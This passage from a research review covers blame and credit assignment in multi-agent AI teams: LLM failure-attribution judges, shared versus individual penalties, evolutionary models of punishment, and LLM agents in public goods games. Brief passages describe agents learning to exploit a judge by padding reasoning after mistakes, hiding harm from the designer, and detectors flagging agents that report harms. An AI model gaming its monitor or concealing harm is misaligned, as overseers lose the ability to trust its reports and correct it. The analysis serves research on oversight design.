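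Accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, a difference of seven or eight questions on a test of 200. Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. After training, 13% of calls to workers improved the team's answer and 4% made it worse. The other 83% made no difference, so most workers got no individual signal.

Li and colleagues classify as harmful one call that asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't yet exist, whereas the planner on its own gave the expected answer, Democratic-Republican. A worker can therefore be blamed for a correct answer if the designer scores the outcome badly.

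Another problem, which Chen and colleagues identify, is that removing an agent changes what every later agent reads. This can bias the credit, and more reruns don't reduce the bias. The bias is the same for all the messages an agent might have written at a given point, but it can differ between agents, which matters when the designer compares their blame.

Calculating a true Shapley value requires many more reruns, because four agents can form 16 groups, ten can form 1,024 and twenty can form more than a million. In a survey of orchestration traces, Zhang concludes that even methods that sample these groups become impractical for teams of the size used in industry. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values only for successful runs. After a failure, their method would penalise the first error and reward later attempts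 to repair it. They have not tested the proposal.

### Using a language model as the judge

It takes less computation to have a language model read the record and decide who was at fault. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes one method in which a model assesses each agent's contribution from the full conversation and another in which the model writes a program to calculate the scores.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of such judges. The judge has to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In 2025, judges that read the whole record at once identified the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that newer models used in the same way identified the right agent in about 62% of cases, but the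 right step in only 15% to 18%. Their own method first maps how each step used information from earlier ones. At its best, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%.

Penalising a particular action requires identifying the right action as well as the right agent. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right agent in 60% of failures from hand-built teams but the right step in only 7%. An agent penalised for the wrong step may learn to avoid something harmless and repeat its real mistake. More than one answer may also be reasonable, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a test that accepts several.

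High scores can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared ten published results with rules that ignore what the agents wrote, such as always blaming the first step. Only six of the results were clearly better than these rules. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a test whose creators had inserted errors into recorded runs. In runs of one agent, the written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Judges trained on these examples scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

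In another test, the judge had to identify every faulty agent in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right set of agents 20.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone. A designer who relied on its verdicts would have penalized an innocent agent, spared a guilty one, or done both in about four in five conversations.

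### When imperfect blame is worse than a shared penalty

Suppose a judge fines one agent 6 after each harm and names the culprit with probability *q*. For an agent with three careful partners, taking care lowers the expected fine by 1.2*q*, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 83%. If *q* is 62%, taking care saves about 0.74, compared with 1.2 under a shared penalty of 6. The shared penalty therefore works better if the designer can't increase the fine.

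If the designer can work out each agent's share of the blame, a fine of about 9.7 restores the incentive and takes far less from the group than the 24 it loses under the shared penalty. Random mistakes are therefore a weak argument for a shared penalty, which agrees with Miceli and Segerson's comparison of fines.

The judge's predictable mistakes are a stronger argument for a shared penalty. Suppose a planner makes an error that becomes visible only when a worker carries out the plan, and the judge always blames the worker. The planner has no incentive to improve, and the worker may learn to stop carrying out plans. More training makes this worse. Under a shared penalty, the planner loses reward when it makes errors, and the effects of those errors on the worker's policy cancel out on average.

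Agents can also learn to exploit a judge. If a judge finds mistakes by looking for where written reasoning stops, an agent can reduce its penalties by writing more after a mistake. Under a shared penalty, an agent gains nothing by shifting blame to a partner, but it can still gain by hiding the harm from the designer.

Imperfect verdicts can still be useful as advice. When Deng and colleagues added their method's diagnoses to a system that writes lessons from past runs, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual lessons. They did not compare the diagnoses with a shared penalty. Designers can also combine individual and team signals. Li and colleagues gave the team's result and each agent's own credit equal weight in training, so a worker that escaped individual blame for a failure still missed the reward for success.

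## Norm enforcement in evolutionary game theory

Group members can also use peer punishment to target individual offenders. Evolutionary game theorists study whether such enforcement can spread and persist in a population. In most of their models, a player keeps a fixed strategy until it copies another player's, rather than learning from its own rewards. Strategies that earn more are copied more often.

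### Evolution by imitation

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, describe a simple rule for copying. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares its payoff with another's. If the other player earned more, the first adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise nothing changes. In an infinitely large population, this rule produces the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed:

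dx_i/dt = x_i·(π_i − π̄).

Here x_i is the share of the population that follows strategy *i*, π_i is its average payoff, and π̄ is the average payoff of the population. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above the population average, even if everyone's payoff is falling.

This happens in the public goods game. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, use groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. A player gets back three-fifths of its own contribution, so a defector, who contributes nothing, earns 0.4 more than a contributor with the same partners. If *x* is the share of contributors, the equation becomes

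dx/dt = −0.4·x·(1 − x).

A population that starts with 90% contributors has only 10% after 11 units of time. The average payoff falls from 1.8 to 0.2, but this doesn't slow the spread of defection, because defectors always earn more than the contributors around them.

### Why peer punishers lose ground

Sasaki and Uchida then add punishers, who contribute and also pay γ to fine each defector in their group an amount β. They reserve the name "cooperator" for a player who contributes but doesn't punish. Let *y* be the share of defectors in the population and *z* the share of punishers. All players benefit equally from other members' contributions, so only the remaining terms affect who earns more:

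cooperator: −0.4

defector: −4βz

punisher: −0.4 − 4γy.

The 4 is the number of other players in the group. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.03. In a population of only defectors and punishers, the punishers do better once they make up about 25% of the population, and die out below that share. A lone punisher among defectors loses 0.52, while the defectors lose almost nothing. Peer punishment can therefore keep defectors out once punishers are common, but punishers can't easily spread when they are rare.

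Once punishment is established, players who cooperate but don't punish undermine it. When there are no defectors, punishers and cooperators earn the same. Occasionally, a player switches to defection at random, which biologists call a mutation. As long as punishers make up more than 20% of the population, the new defector earns less than the cooperators and soon disappears. Until then, punishers give up some of their payoff to fine the defector and cooperators don't, so the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls. After enough of these episodes, punishers make up less than 20% of the population, and defection takes over when the next defector appears.

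Defectors can also punish contributors (antisocial punishment), as some people have done in experiments. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) gives an example in which contributing reduces a player's payoff by 0.1. Punishing reduces it by up to another 0.1, depending on how many group members are targets, and being punished reduces it by up to 0.5, depending on how many are punishers. In a large group made up only of defectors and contributors who punish them, the contributors win if they make up more than a third of the group. If the defectors punish them back, the contributors need to make up more than 58%. Other theorists had expected contributors to do better in a population divided into small groups, but Powers and colleagues found that antisocial punishment could still prevent cooperation under a range of group sizes and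 rates of mixing.

Punishment works better when contributions reinforce one another. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025), the multiplier rises with the number of contributors, and this strengthens the effect of punishment on cooperation. In the four-agent example, contributions of care also reinforce one another.

### Punishing those who don't punish

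In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a rule that members must also punish anyone who sees an offence and ignores it. In his simulations, a defector gained 3 points and hurt everyone else a little. Punishing a defector took 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Under the metanorm, an agent that ignored a defection saved 2 points but risked losing 9, so it did better to punish if its chance of being punished for ignoring the defection was above about 22%. The simulated populations suppressed defection under this rule.

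Later researchers disagree about how reliable the result is. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and could get the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some parameters. The length matters partly because of mutation. As *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains, a population without mutation stops changing once every agent follows the same strategy. With mutation, it can eventually leave any state, so a short run may show only a temporary success. But *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod's findings. It also found that, contrary to his suggestion, agents needn't be equally ready to punish defectors and non-punishers.

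A metanorm has two weaknesses that more simulations can't remove. First, as *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva et al., 2010) points out, someone has to punish those who ignore non-punishers, and so on without end. Second, if everyone contributes, there are no offences to punish, so cooperators who don't punish look just like punishers. The number of these cooperators can then grow by chance until defectors are able to return.

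### Opting out, staying local and excluding offenders

Sigmund and colleagues also let players stay out of the game. In their version, a contribution of 1 is tripled and goes only to the other players in the group. Each player earns 2 if all contribute and 0 if all defect, while a player who stays out always earns 1.

The option to stay out produces a cycle. Defecting is best when most players contribute, and staying out is best when most players defect. When most players stay out, the few who take part meet in small groups. Some of these groups happen to consist mainly of contributors, who do well enough for others to copy them. Each return to cooperation gives punishers another chance to establish themselves.

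Sigmund and colleagues calculated the long-run result for players who always copy a more successful strategy and rarely switch strategies at random. In a population of 92 where players can opt out, peer punishers dominate about 94% of the time. If everyone has to take part, defectors take over for good. A designer who assigns agents to a team usually gives them no way to opt out, so this solution may not be available.

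Spatial structure can also protect punishers. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) placed players on a square grid, where they played with their neighbours and copied those who did better. Defectors spread first, while cooperators and punishers formed separate clusters among them. Cooperators recovered for a time but then lost ground to defectors. Punishers resisted defectors better and moved into the areas cooperators had lost. If the fine was large enough compared with the cost of punishing, punishers eventually displaced cooperators without competing with them directly.

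Occasional mutations to defection therefore reduce the ratio of punishers to cooperators in a well-mixed population, but on the grid they speed up the punishers' victory, which could otherwise take an extremely long time. Helbing and colleagues also included defectors who punish other defectors, much like Heckathorn's hypocrites. These usually died out quickly, but under a narrow range of conditions they survived alongside the punishers and helped them defeat the other defectors.

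Sasaki and Uchida propose excluding defectors from the shared benefit instead of fining them. A lone excluder among four defectors keeps all of its tripled contribution, a net gain of 2 before subtracting the cost of exclusion. If excluding each defector takes less than 0.5 from its payoff, it does better than the defectors and its strategy can spread from a single player. Excluders can also do better on average than cooperators, because an excluder always belongs to a group that keeps defectors out, while a cooperator may not. But if monitoring for defectors lowers excluders' payoffs even when nobody defects, cooperators replace them.

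### A punishment fund paid in advance

With pool punishment, members pay into a fund before the game, and the fund then pays for penalties. This is like paying for a police force, whereas peer punishers penalize offenders themselves. Members have to pay even when nobody offends, but anyone who doesn't pay is easy to identify. Members can therefore punish these second-order free-riders even if everyone contributes to the public good.

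In Sigmund and colleagues' main example, each pool punisher pays 0.7 into the fund. If everyone pays, each earns 1.3, whereas each member of a population of peer punishers earns 2 when there is nobody to punish. The table gives the long-run results under the same assumptions as before.

| Type of punishment | If players can opt out | If everyone must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | punishers dominate 94% of the time in a population of 92 | defectors take over |
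| Fund that fines only defectors | punishers dominate a seventh of the time | defectors take over |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | punishers always dominate | defectors take over |

When peer punishers compete with pool punishers, who pay into a shared punishment fund, peer punishers win if the fund fines only defectors. Pool punishers win if it also fines cooperators who don't pay into it, and the group then gives up some income for more stable cooperation. People seem willing to make this trade-off. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose a fund when it also punished these non-payers.

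Ishikawa and Fontanari show how a punishment fund can survive even when nobody can opt out. In their model, the fund works only if enough members pay, and once it has enough payers, they share its cost. Suppose contributing to the public good costs 1, half of a large group must pay for the fund to work, and each payer's fee is 1 until that point. If everyone pays, the fee falls to 0.5. Paying is then stable if the fine for not paying into the fund is above 0.5 and the fine for contributing to neither the public good nor the fund is above 1.5. But a population of defectors is also stable, because a single payer can't set up the fund.

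*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that pool punishment rarely emerges in large populations because of second-order free-riders, even if players can opt out. A temporary fund for rewarding cooperation could help it emerge. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) uses a model that allows every possible strategy, including coordinated punishment of cooperators. Coordinated punishment of defectors could still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited its stability.

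A designer of artificial agents can prevent them from free-riding on enforcement by deducting a fee from every agent's reward to fund a monitor, although the monitor still has to identify the offenders.

### Fining every member

In some evolutionary models, an outside authority imposes a shared penalty. Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015), in *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*, took their example from a Chinese nature reserve, where officials who detect an illegal activity fine every household in the group responsible for that area. In their model, an authority inspects a group of *N* players with probability *p* and fines every member an amount *F* if it finds at least one defector.

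A player saves c·(1 − r/N) by defecting, where *c* is the contribution and *r* the multiplier. Contributing protects the player from the fine only if all the other members contribute. If a share *x* of the population contributes, that happens with probability x^(N−1). Contributors therefore spread when

p·F·x^(N−1) > c·(1 − r/N).

With five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, defecting saves a player 0.4. If the expected fine p·F is twice this saving, contributors spread only if they already make up at least 84% of the population. In groups of 20, with the expected fine still twice the saving, they need to make up about 96%. Universal defection is stable whatever the fine, because a lone contributor can't prevent its group from being fined. In the four-agent example, by contrast, a large enough penalty removes the bad equilibrium, because each careful agent lowers the chance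 of harm.

Chen and colleagues let contributors punish defectors after the group is fined, which makes cooperation easier to establish. But the model doesn't solve the second-order free-rider problem, because every contributor punishes with the same fixed probability, so players can't evolve to leave the punishing to others.

In the model, cooperation did worst in groups of intermediate size, because defecting saves less in a small group and a large group has more members who might punish a defector. The field study that inspired the model had found that intermediate groups did best, but it covered only a narrow range of sizes.

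### A lender who stops after too many defaults

*Evolution of cooperation with joint liability* (Wang, Su and Wang, 2021) models group lending of the kind used by the Grameen Bank. A lender visits N borrowers in random order and offers each a loan of *c*. Each recipient invests the loan and earns *b*, which is larger than *c*. Cooperators and punishers repay the loan, but defectors keep it. After *m* defaults, the lender stops lending. Each punisher then pays γ/(N − 1) per defector to fine that defector β/(N − 1).

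If N_D borrowers are defectors and N_P are punishers, the average payoffs are

cooperator: min{m/(N_D + 1), 1}·(b − c)

punisher: min{m/(N_D + 1), 1}·(b − c) − γ·N_D/(N − 1)

defector: min{m/N_D, 1}·b − β·N_P/(N − 1).

The first part of each formula is the borrower's chance of a loan. If the lender stops after a single default, an honest borrower receives a loan only if it comes before all N_D defectors, which happens with probability 1/(N_D + 1). Exactly one defector also receives a loan, so each defector's chance is 1/N_D.

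Suppose a group of 100 borrowers has 9 defectors, 50 punishers and 41 cooperators, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.3.

| | Lender never stops | Lender stops after one default |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Punisher | 1.97 | 0.17 |
| Defector, before fines | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Defector, after fines | 1.99 | −0.68 |

The strict lender makes everyone much poorer, including the 91 honest borrowers, but it also reduces the advantage of defaulting, before fines, from 1 to 0.13. The punishers' fines, which are the same in both columns, now far outweigh that advantage.

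Wang and colleagues worked out when honest borrowers, meaning cooperators and punishers together, make up more than two-thirds of the population in the long run. Two of the three strategies repay, so this is the share they would have if copying were completely random. Let *d* be m/N, the share of borrowers who can default before the lender stops. Honest borrowers are favoured if

β − γ > 4c·(d − d·ln d).

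The right-hand side is four times A, the average advantage of defaulting. While the share of defectors, *z*, is below *d*, everyone receives a loan and a defector gains *c* by keeping it. Above *d*, only a fraction d/z of defectors receive one, so their average gain is c·d/z. Averaging over *z* from 0 to 1 gives A = c·(d − d·ln d).

In a population of punishers and defectors, the fines minus the cost of imposing them average (β − γ)/2, so punishers have an average advantage over defectors of (β − γ)/2 − A. Cooperators impose no fines, so their average advantage over defectors is −A. The sum of the two advantages is positive when β − γ > 4A, which is the condition above.

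If *c* is 1, the fine is 2 and the cost of punishing is 0.3, the left-hand side is 1.7. If the lender never stops, *d* is 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so honest borrowers are not favoured. They are favoured if *d* is below about 0.145, so a lender with 100 borrowers must stop after at most 14 defaults. As *d* approaches zero, the fine only has to exceed the cost of punishing.

The condition assumes a large population and weak selection, meaning that borrowers only slightly favour the more successful strategy when they copy. The population then passes through every mixture of strategies, and the result depends on average differences. Wang and colleagues also simulated stronger selection and found that a moderate strength was best for cooperation. When borrowers copied success too reliably, they abandoned punishment before it had eliminated the defectors.

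Wang and colleagues say that joint liability can keep cooperation high without punishment. But without fines, the left-hand side of the condition is zero and honest borrowers are never favoured. When a lender with 100 borrowers stops after one default, A is only about 0.06, so defectors have very little advantage. The honest borrowers' large share in that case is probably due mostly to chance.

In an infinitely large population, where the replicator equation applies, universal default is always stable because a lone honest borrower among defectors earns *d*·c less than they do. A stricter lender can make that difference tiny but can't reverse it. Populations made up only of cooperators and punishers are also stable if the share of punishers is above c/β, which is half in this example. A lower *d* increases the range of starting points that lead to full repayment.

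Joint liability doesn't remove second-order free-riding either, because punishers earn less than cooperators whenever anyone defaults. The model also assumes that the lender never mistakes an honest borrower for a defaulter. If the lender stops after one default, a single mistake would end lending to everyone who hadn't yet received a loan.

### When nobody can recognise the defectors

A fig tree may respond to how well its wasps pollinate it as a group without being able to detect which ones contribute. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) models shared penalties for such cases, where a punisher can't distinguish cooperators from defectors.

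They used the snowdrift game. The name comes from drivers stuck behind a snowdrift who all benefit if any of them clears the road. If at least one of N players cooperates, everyone receives *b*, and the *k* cooperators split the cost *c* equally. Every player then receives the same penalty,

p·(1 − 1/(N − k + 1)),

where *p* sets its severity. The penalty is zero if everyone cooperates, p/2 if there is one defector, 2p/3 if there are two and 3p/4 if there are three. Each additional defector therefore adds less than the one before.

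If everyone else cooperates, a player saves its share of the work, c/N, by defecting, but causes a penalty of p/2. Full cooperation is therefore stable if

p > 2c/N.

In this game, a larger group needs a smaller penalty because each member has less work to avoid. Universal defection is not stable, since a player whose partners all defect gains at least *b* − *c* by doing the job. The population can still settle on a mixture of cooperators and defectors. For five players with *b* at 1, *c* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.1, under the replicator equation, the population reaches full cooperation only if more than about 94% of players already cooperate. Otherwise, it settles at about 49% cooperators. Raising *p* to 0.5 removes this mixed state, and any population with some cooperators ends up fully cooperative.

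Gao and colleagues found that a shared reward was less effective than punishment. To make full cooperation stable, the reward had to exceed (N − 1)·c, which is 4c for five players and 19c for 20. They suggest that people and other animals respond more promptly to punishment than to reward, but their model includes no such difference. Its results come from the formulas it uses for the penalty and the reward. The last player to cooperate removes a penalty of p/2, but the model's threshold for a reward of size *w* implies that this player adds only w/(N·(N − 1)) to the reward. A reward that rose more steeply near full cooperation could work as well as the punishment.

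### Imitators and reward-maximising learners

A shared penalty can have opposite effects on an agent that copies others and one that learns from its own rewards. Suppose the penalty in the four-agent example is 6 and only one agent is careless. On average, it loses 1.2 per round while each of its careful partners loses 2.2. If it took care, it would lose only 1. An agent that copies whoever does better has no reason to change, since its partners lose more than it does, but one that learns from its own rewards can do better by taking care.

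| What the careless agent compares | Payoff from carelessness | Payoff from care | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own average reward from each action | −1.2 | −1.0 | learns to take care |
| Its payoff with a partner's in the same group | −1.2 | −2.2 | stays careless |
| Its payoff with that of an agent in an all-careful group | −1.2 | −1.0 | copies the careful agent |

If agents copy only members of their own group, a larger penalty does not stop carelessness from spreading. With a penalty of 600, the careless agent loses 120 and each of its partners loses 121, so it still scores higher than they do. A designer who replaced the lowest-scoring agent in each team with a copy of the highest-scoring one would therefore spread carelessness, whereas copying agents from the highest-scoring team would tend to spread care.

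When groups form at random from a large population, imitators compare averages across many groups. Care then spreads under the same condition that makes it worthwhile for an agent unsure of its partners. With a penalty of 6, more than about 70% of the population must already be careful for care to spread. Some simple reinforcement-learning rules follow an equation of the same form as the replicator equation, where *x* is an agent's probability of choosing an action rather than the share of a population that chooses it. Learners that use these rules can reach the same equilibria as imitators, but they have to try both actions themselves, while imitators need to see what others earn.

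The joint-liability model has only one group, so borrowers have no better-run group to copy. The losses they all share don't help honesty spread. The strict lender helps only by reducing the gain from defaulting.

Reward-maximising borrowers in that model would also need fines to make them repay. A borrower decides whether to default after receiving its loan, so its choice can't affect its own chance of getting one. Suppose the lender stops after one default and nine other borrowers are defectors. The borrower has a 10% chance of a loan either way, and planning to default raises its expected payoff by 0.1 before fines. With the fines in the example, five punishers would be enough to deter it. If all the others repaid, the gain would be 1, and deterring it would take 50 punishers. Real borrowers have another reason to repay, because a default can keep them from getting future loans, but the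 model doesn't include these.

The incentive for second-order free-riding also changes if offenders can learn. In most of the evolutionary models, a defector keeps defecting after a fine, so a punisher gets nothing back. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) considers repeated games in which defectors start cooperating when punishment makes defection unprofitable. In a typical experiment, three players double their contributions and share them equally, and a punisher can pay 1 to take 3 from a defector. Roberts calculates that, if enough rounds remain, the punisher gets back 6 for each unit spent on punishment, through the defector's later contributions.

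When one punisher is enough to change a defector's behaviour, free-riding returns, as in the volunteer's dilemma. In an example where a player who cooperates loses as much as each of the others gains, Roberts finds that the population settles at about two-thirds punishers.

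## Learning agents that punish one another individually

In most evolutionary models, a punisher has a fixed strategy, which spreads if others copy it. A learning agent can instead try punishing as one of its actions, and it has to learn from its own rewards whether to punish and whom.

### Why agents rarely discover the value of punishing

Suppose the shared penalty in the four-agent example is only 4, and one agent is careless. It has no reason to change, because taking care would reduce its penalties by 0.8 per round but require it to give up 1. Its carelessness also lowers each partner's reward by 0.8 per round. Suppose the agents can also see who was careless, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another's by 3. If one careful agent punished the careless one in a tenth of rounds, the careless agent would lose another 0.3 per round, enough to make care worthwhile. The punisher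 would give up 0.1 per round until its partner changed, then gain 0.8 per round.

A standard learning agent is unlikely to find this out. When it fines its partner, it loses 1 immediately, but one fine changes the partner's policy only slightly, so the partner is about as careless in the next round. The policy-gradient update improves an agent's return given how its partners currently behave, so it includes the loss of 1 but not the partner's gradual improvement. The agent will probably stop fining before its partner has learned anything. Even if it persisted, its careful partners could free-ride on its fines.

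*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave a punishing action to several existing learning methods. Ordinary independent learners never learned to use it effectively. In one game, two agents collected coins, and an agent lost 2 points whenever its partner took a coin of the agent's colour. With LOLA, a method that accounts for how partners learn, agents took fewer of each other's coins but didn't stop entirely.

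Designers have therefore given agents some other reason to punish. The most direct way is to let the punisher keep the fine, as *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien) does. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who can punish | What the punisher gives up | What the target loses | Why agents punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms learned from public sanctions | any agent within range | a move | 25 steps, then 10 points for a second hit | a bonus for punishing what the group punishes |
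| Reward for punishing defectors | the target's partner or an outsider | 10 | 3 | a payment of 7 or 12 if the target defected |
| Punisher keeps the fine | a randomly matched partner | nothing | the fine | they receive the fine |
| Adaptive punishment | any agent that can see the target | up to *c* | up to δ | a fixed rule makes them |

### Paying agents to punish defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi had five agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. With direct punishment, the two players decided after each round whether to punish each other. With third-party punishment, two other agents chosen at random each decided whether to punish a different player. Each agent also had a public reputation, which rose when it cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished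 a cooperator. In some versions, agents used these reputations to choose their partners.

In one version, punishing a defector left the punisher 3 points worse off. No population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even when a good reputation could attract more partners. In the other version, the designer's payment solved this second-order problem by leaving the punisher 2 points better off, and every population learned to cooperate.

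The agents still had to learn whom to punish. With direct punishment, they often punished cooperators at first, which discouraged cooperation. Defection stayed common until about the 350th of 2,000 episodes, by which time the agents had learned to punish only defectors. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread sooner, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before the agents had seen enough of them to learn to tell them from cooperators.

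Combining the two kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many chances to punish someone needlessly. Direct punishment with a choice of partners produced the highest total reward, with slightly less cooperation.

### Learning norms from public sanctions

Dasgupta and Musolesi decided in advance which acts deserved punishment, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents decide. A public record showed whether an agent fired its beam each time another agent was within range. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is seeing. The agent earned a bonus for firing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and lost twice as much for firing when it didn't.

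In one of their two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, the other half get double from green, and none prefers blue. All the agents would gain if they planted a single colour, but each would rather eat than plant. Free-riders are easy to spot, because an agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating.

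Agents with the classifier and the bonus planted more of a single colour and earned more, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They fired about as often as ordinary agents, so the improvement must have come from choosing better targets. In the other game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, returns also rose, but the agents also fired more often.

The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training. If agents start out planting blue berries and punishing those who plant nothing, the group can settle on blue, as some groups did, even though blue is nobody's favourite. Red or green would have given half the agents twice the reward per berry and the other half the same reward as blue. Public sanctions can therefore produce a norm that is better than none but not the best available.

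Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued, returns rose sharply and then declined. One possible reason is that once free-riding becomes rare, a classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. Another is that agents still exploring sometimes punish cooperators, which trains the classifier to recommend punishing cooperators. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. Agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the public record.

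### Letting the punisher keep the fine

In Schmid and colleagues' scheme, agents meet in random pairs. Each agent chooses an action and, at the same time, names an action to penalise. If its partner takes the named action, the fine moves from the partner to the punisher. An agent loses nothing by guessing wrong, so it has no reason to leave punishing to others.

They tested it in a public goods game with up to 128 agents. More than 90% of agents eventually contributed when there were fines, while cooperation stayed low and unstable without them. In a group of 64 with a fine of 160, about 50 agents contributed and penalised free-riders. About 10 contributed but penalised other contributors, and 4 contributed nothing and penalised contributors.

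The minority of agents that named "contribute" had the better strategy. With 60 of the 64 agents contributing, naming "contribute" wins the fine about 94% of the time and earns about 150 per round, compared with about 10 for naming "free-ride". If every agent learned this, contributing would become the action most likely to be fined. Schmid and colleagues suggest that cooperation may have lasted in the two-player version because the agents gradually stopped exploring, and the same could be true here. Dasgupta and Musolesi's payment avoids the problem because it depends on whether the target actually defected, which someone has to check.

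Profitable fines can also distract agents from their task. When Tang and colleagues tested this method in four games, its agents pursued fines at the expense of the task in three of them, and earned less than ordinary independent learners.

### Learning whom to punish and when to stop

Tang and colleagues' method separates judging from punishing. Each agent first trains a detector to identify which of a partner's possible actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. The detector spreads probability over those actions, and an action counts as defection if it gets more than an equal share, which is 20% when there are five possible actions.

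The agent then punishes according to a fixed rule. It fines a defector with probability *p*, and the fine is larger for actions the detector rates as more harmful. In a public goods game, players who gave nothing faced the full fine, those who made partial contributions of two sizes faced 79% and 70% of it, and those who contributed fully faced none. *p* starts at 1 and falls with each period in which punishment fails to reduce a partner's defections. If punishment has failed in three periods out of ten, *p* is 0.7.

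With five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a player gains 0.4 by keeping its endowment instead of contributing it. If the other four each fine it δ for doing so, contributing gives the higher payoff when δ is above 0.1. The punisher's cost *c* doesn't affect this threshold, because a player bears the cost of the fines it imposes whether or not it contributes. In the experiments, a δ of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every value of *c* tested, up to 1.4. A higher *c* did make learning harder when δ was 0.2, and cooperation was complete only when *c* was 0.4 or less.

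The detector mattered far more than the changing probability. In a game where four agents share the benefit of clearing snow, the group earned 119.6 with the full method, 31.8 with an untrained detector and 119.5 with *p* fixed at 1. Results were similar in the other three games. The changing probability helped mainly against partners programmed to always defect, because the agent stopped wasting fines on them. But it also lets an agent escape punishment by ignoring it for long enough.

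Tang and colleagues criticise methods that reward punishers as unrealistic, but a rule forces their own agents to punish. This removes second-order free-riding, but it is possible only if one designer controls all the agents. The detector also detects losses to the punisher rather than wrongdoing, so it would miss a harm to outsiders unless that harm lowered the punisher's own reward, as it does under a shared penalty. Under a shared penalty, however, the detector might also learn to flag a partner that reports a hidden harm.

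Some designers won't want agents to be able to hurt one another. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman leave punishment to a central regulator. The regulator is also a learning agent, and it adjusts a rule to raise the players' total reward. Players who break the rule receive a fine. Harsher fines and more frequent changes to the rule tended to produce better results.

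### Language models in public goods games

Language models don't have to discover punishment by trial and error, because their training text describes it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member 1 token or to take away 3. The table shows some of the results alongside figures from an earlier experiment with people.

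| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Joined the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while the two models without extended reasoning, Llama and GPT-4o, hardly punished at all. The reasoning models (the last three rows) contributed less, and o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. All of these models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones. The Avalon-M1 agents described earlier, for example, contributed 94% to 97% of their endowment when their game had a punishment stage.

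*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared a public goods game with and without punishment, using six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In comparable experiments with people, punishment raised final contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. The last column gives the extra punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed, so a positive number means more generous players were punished more.

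| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
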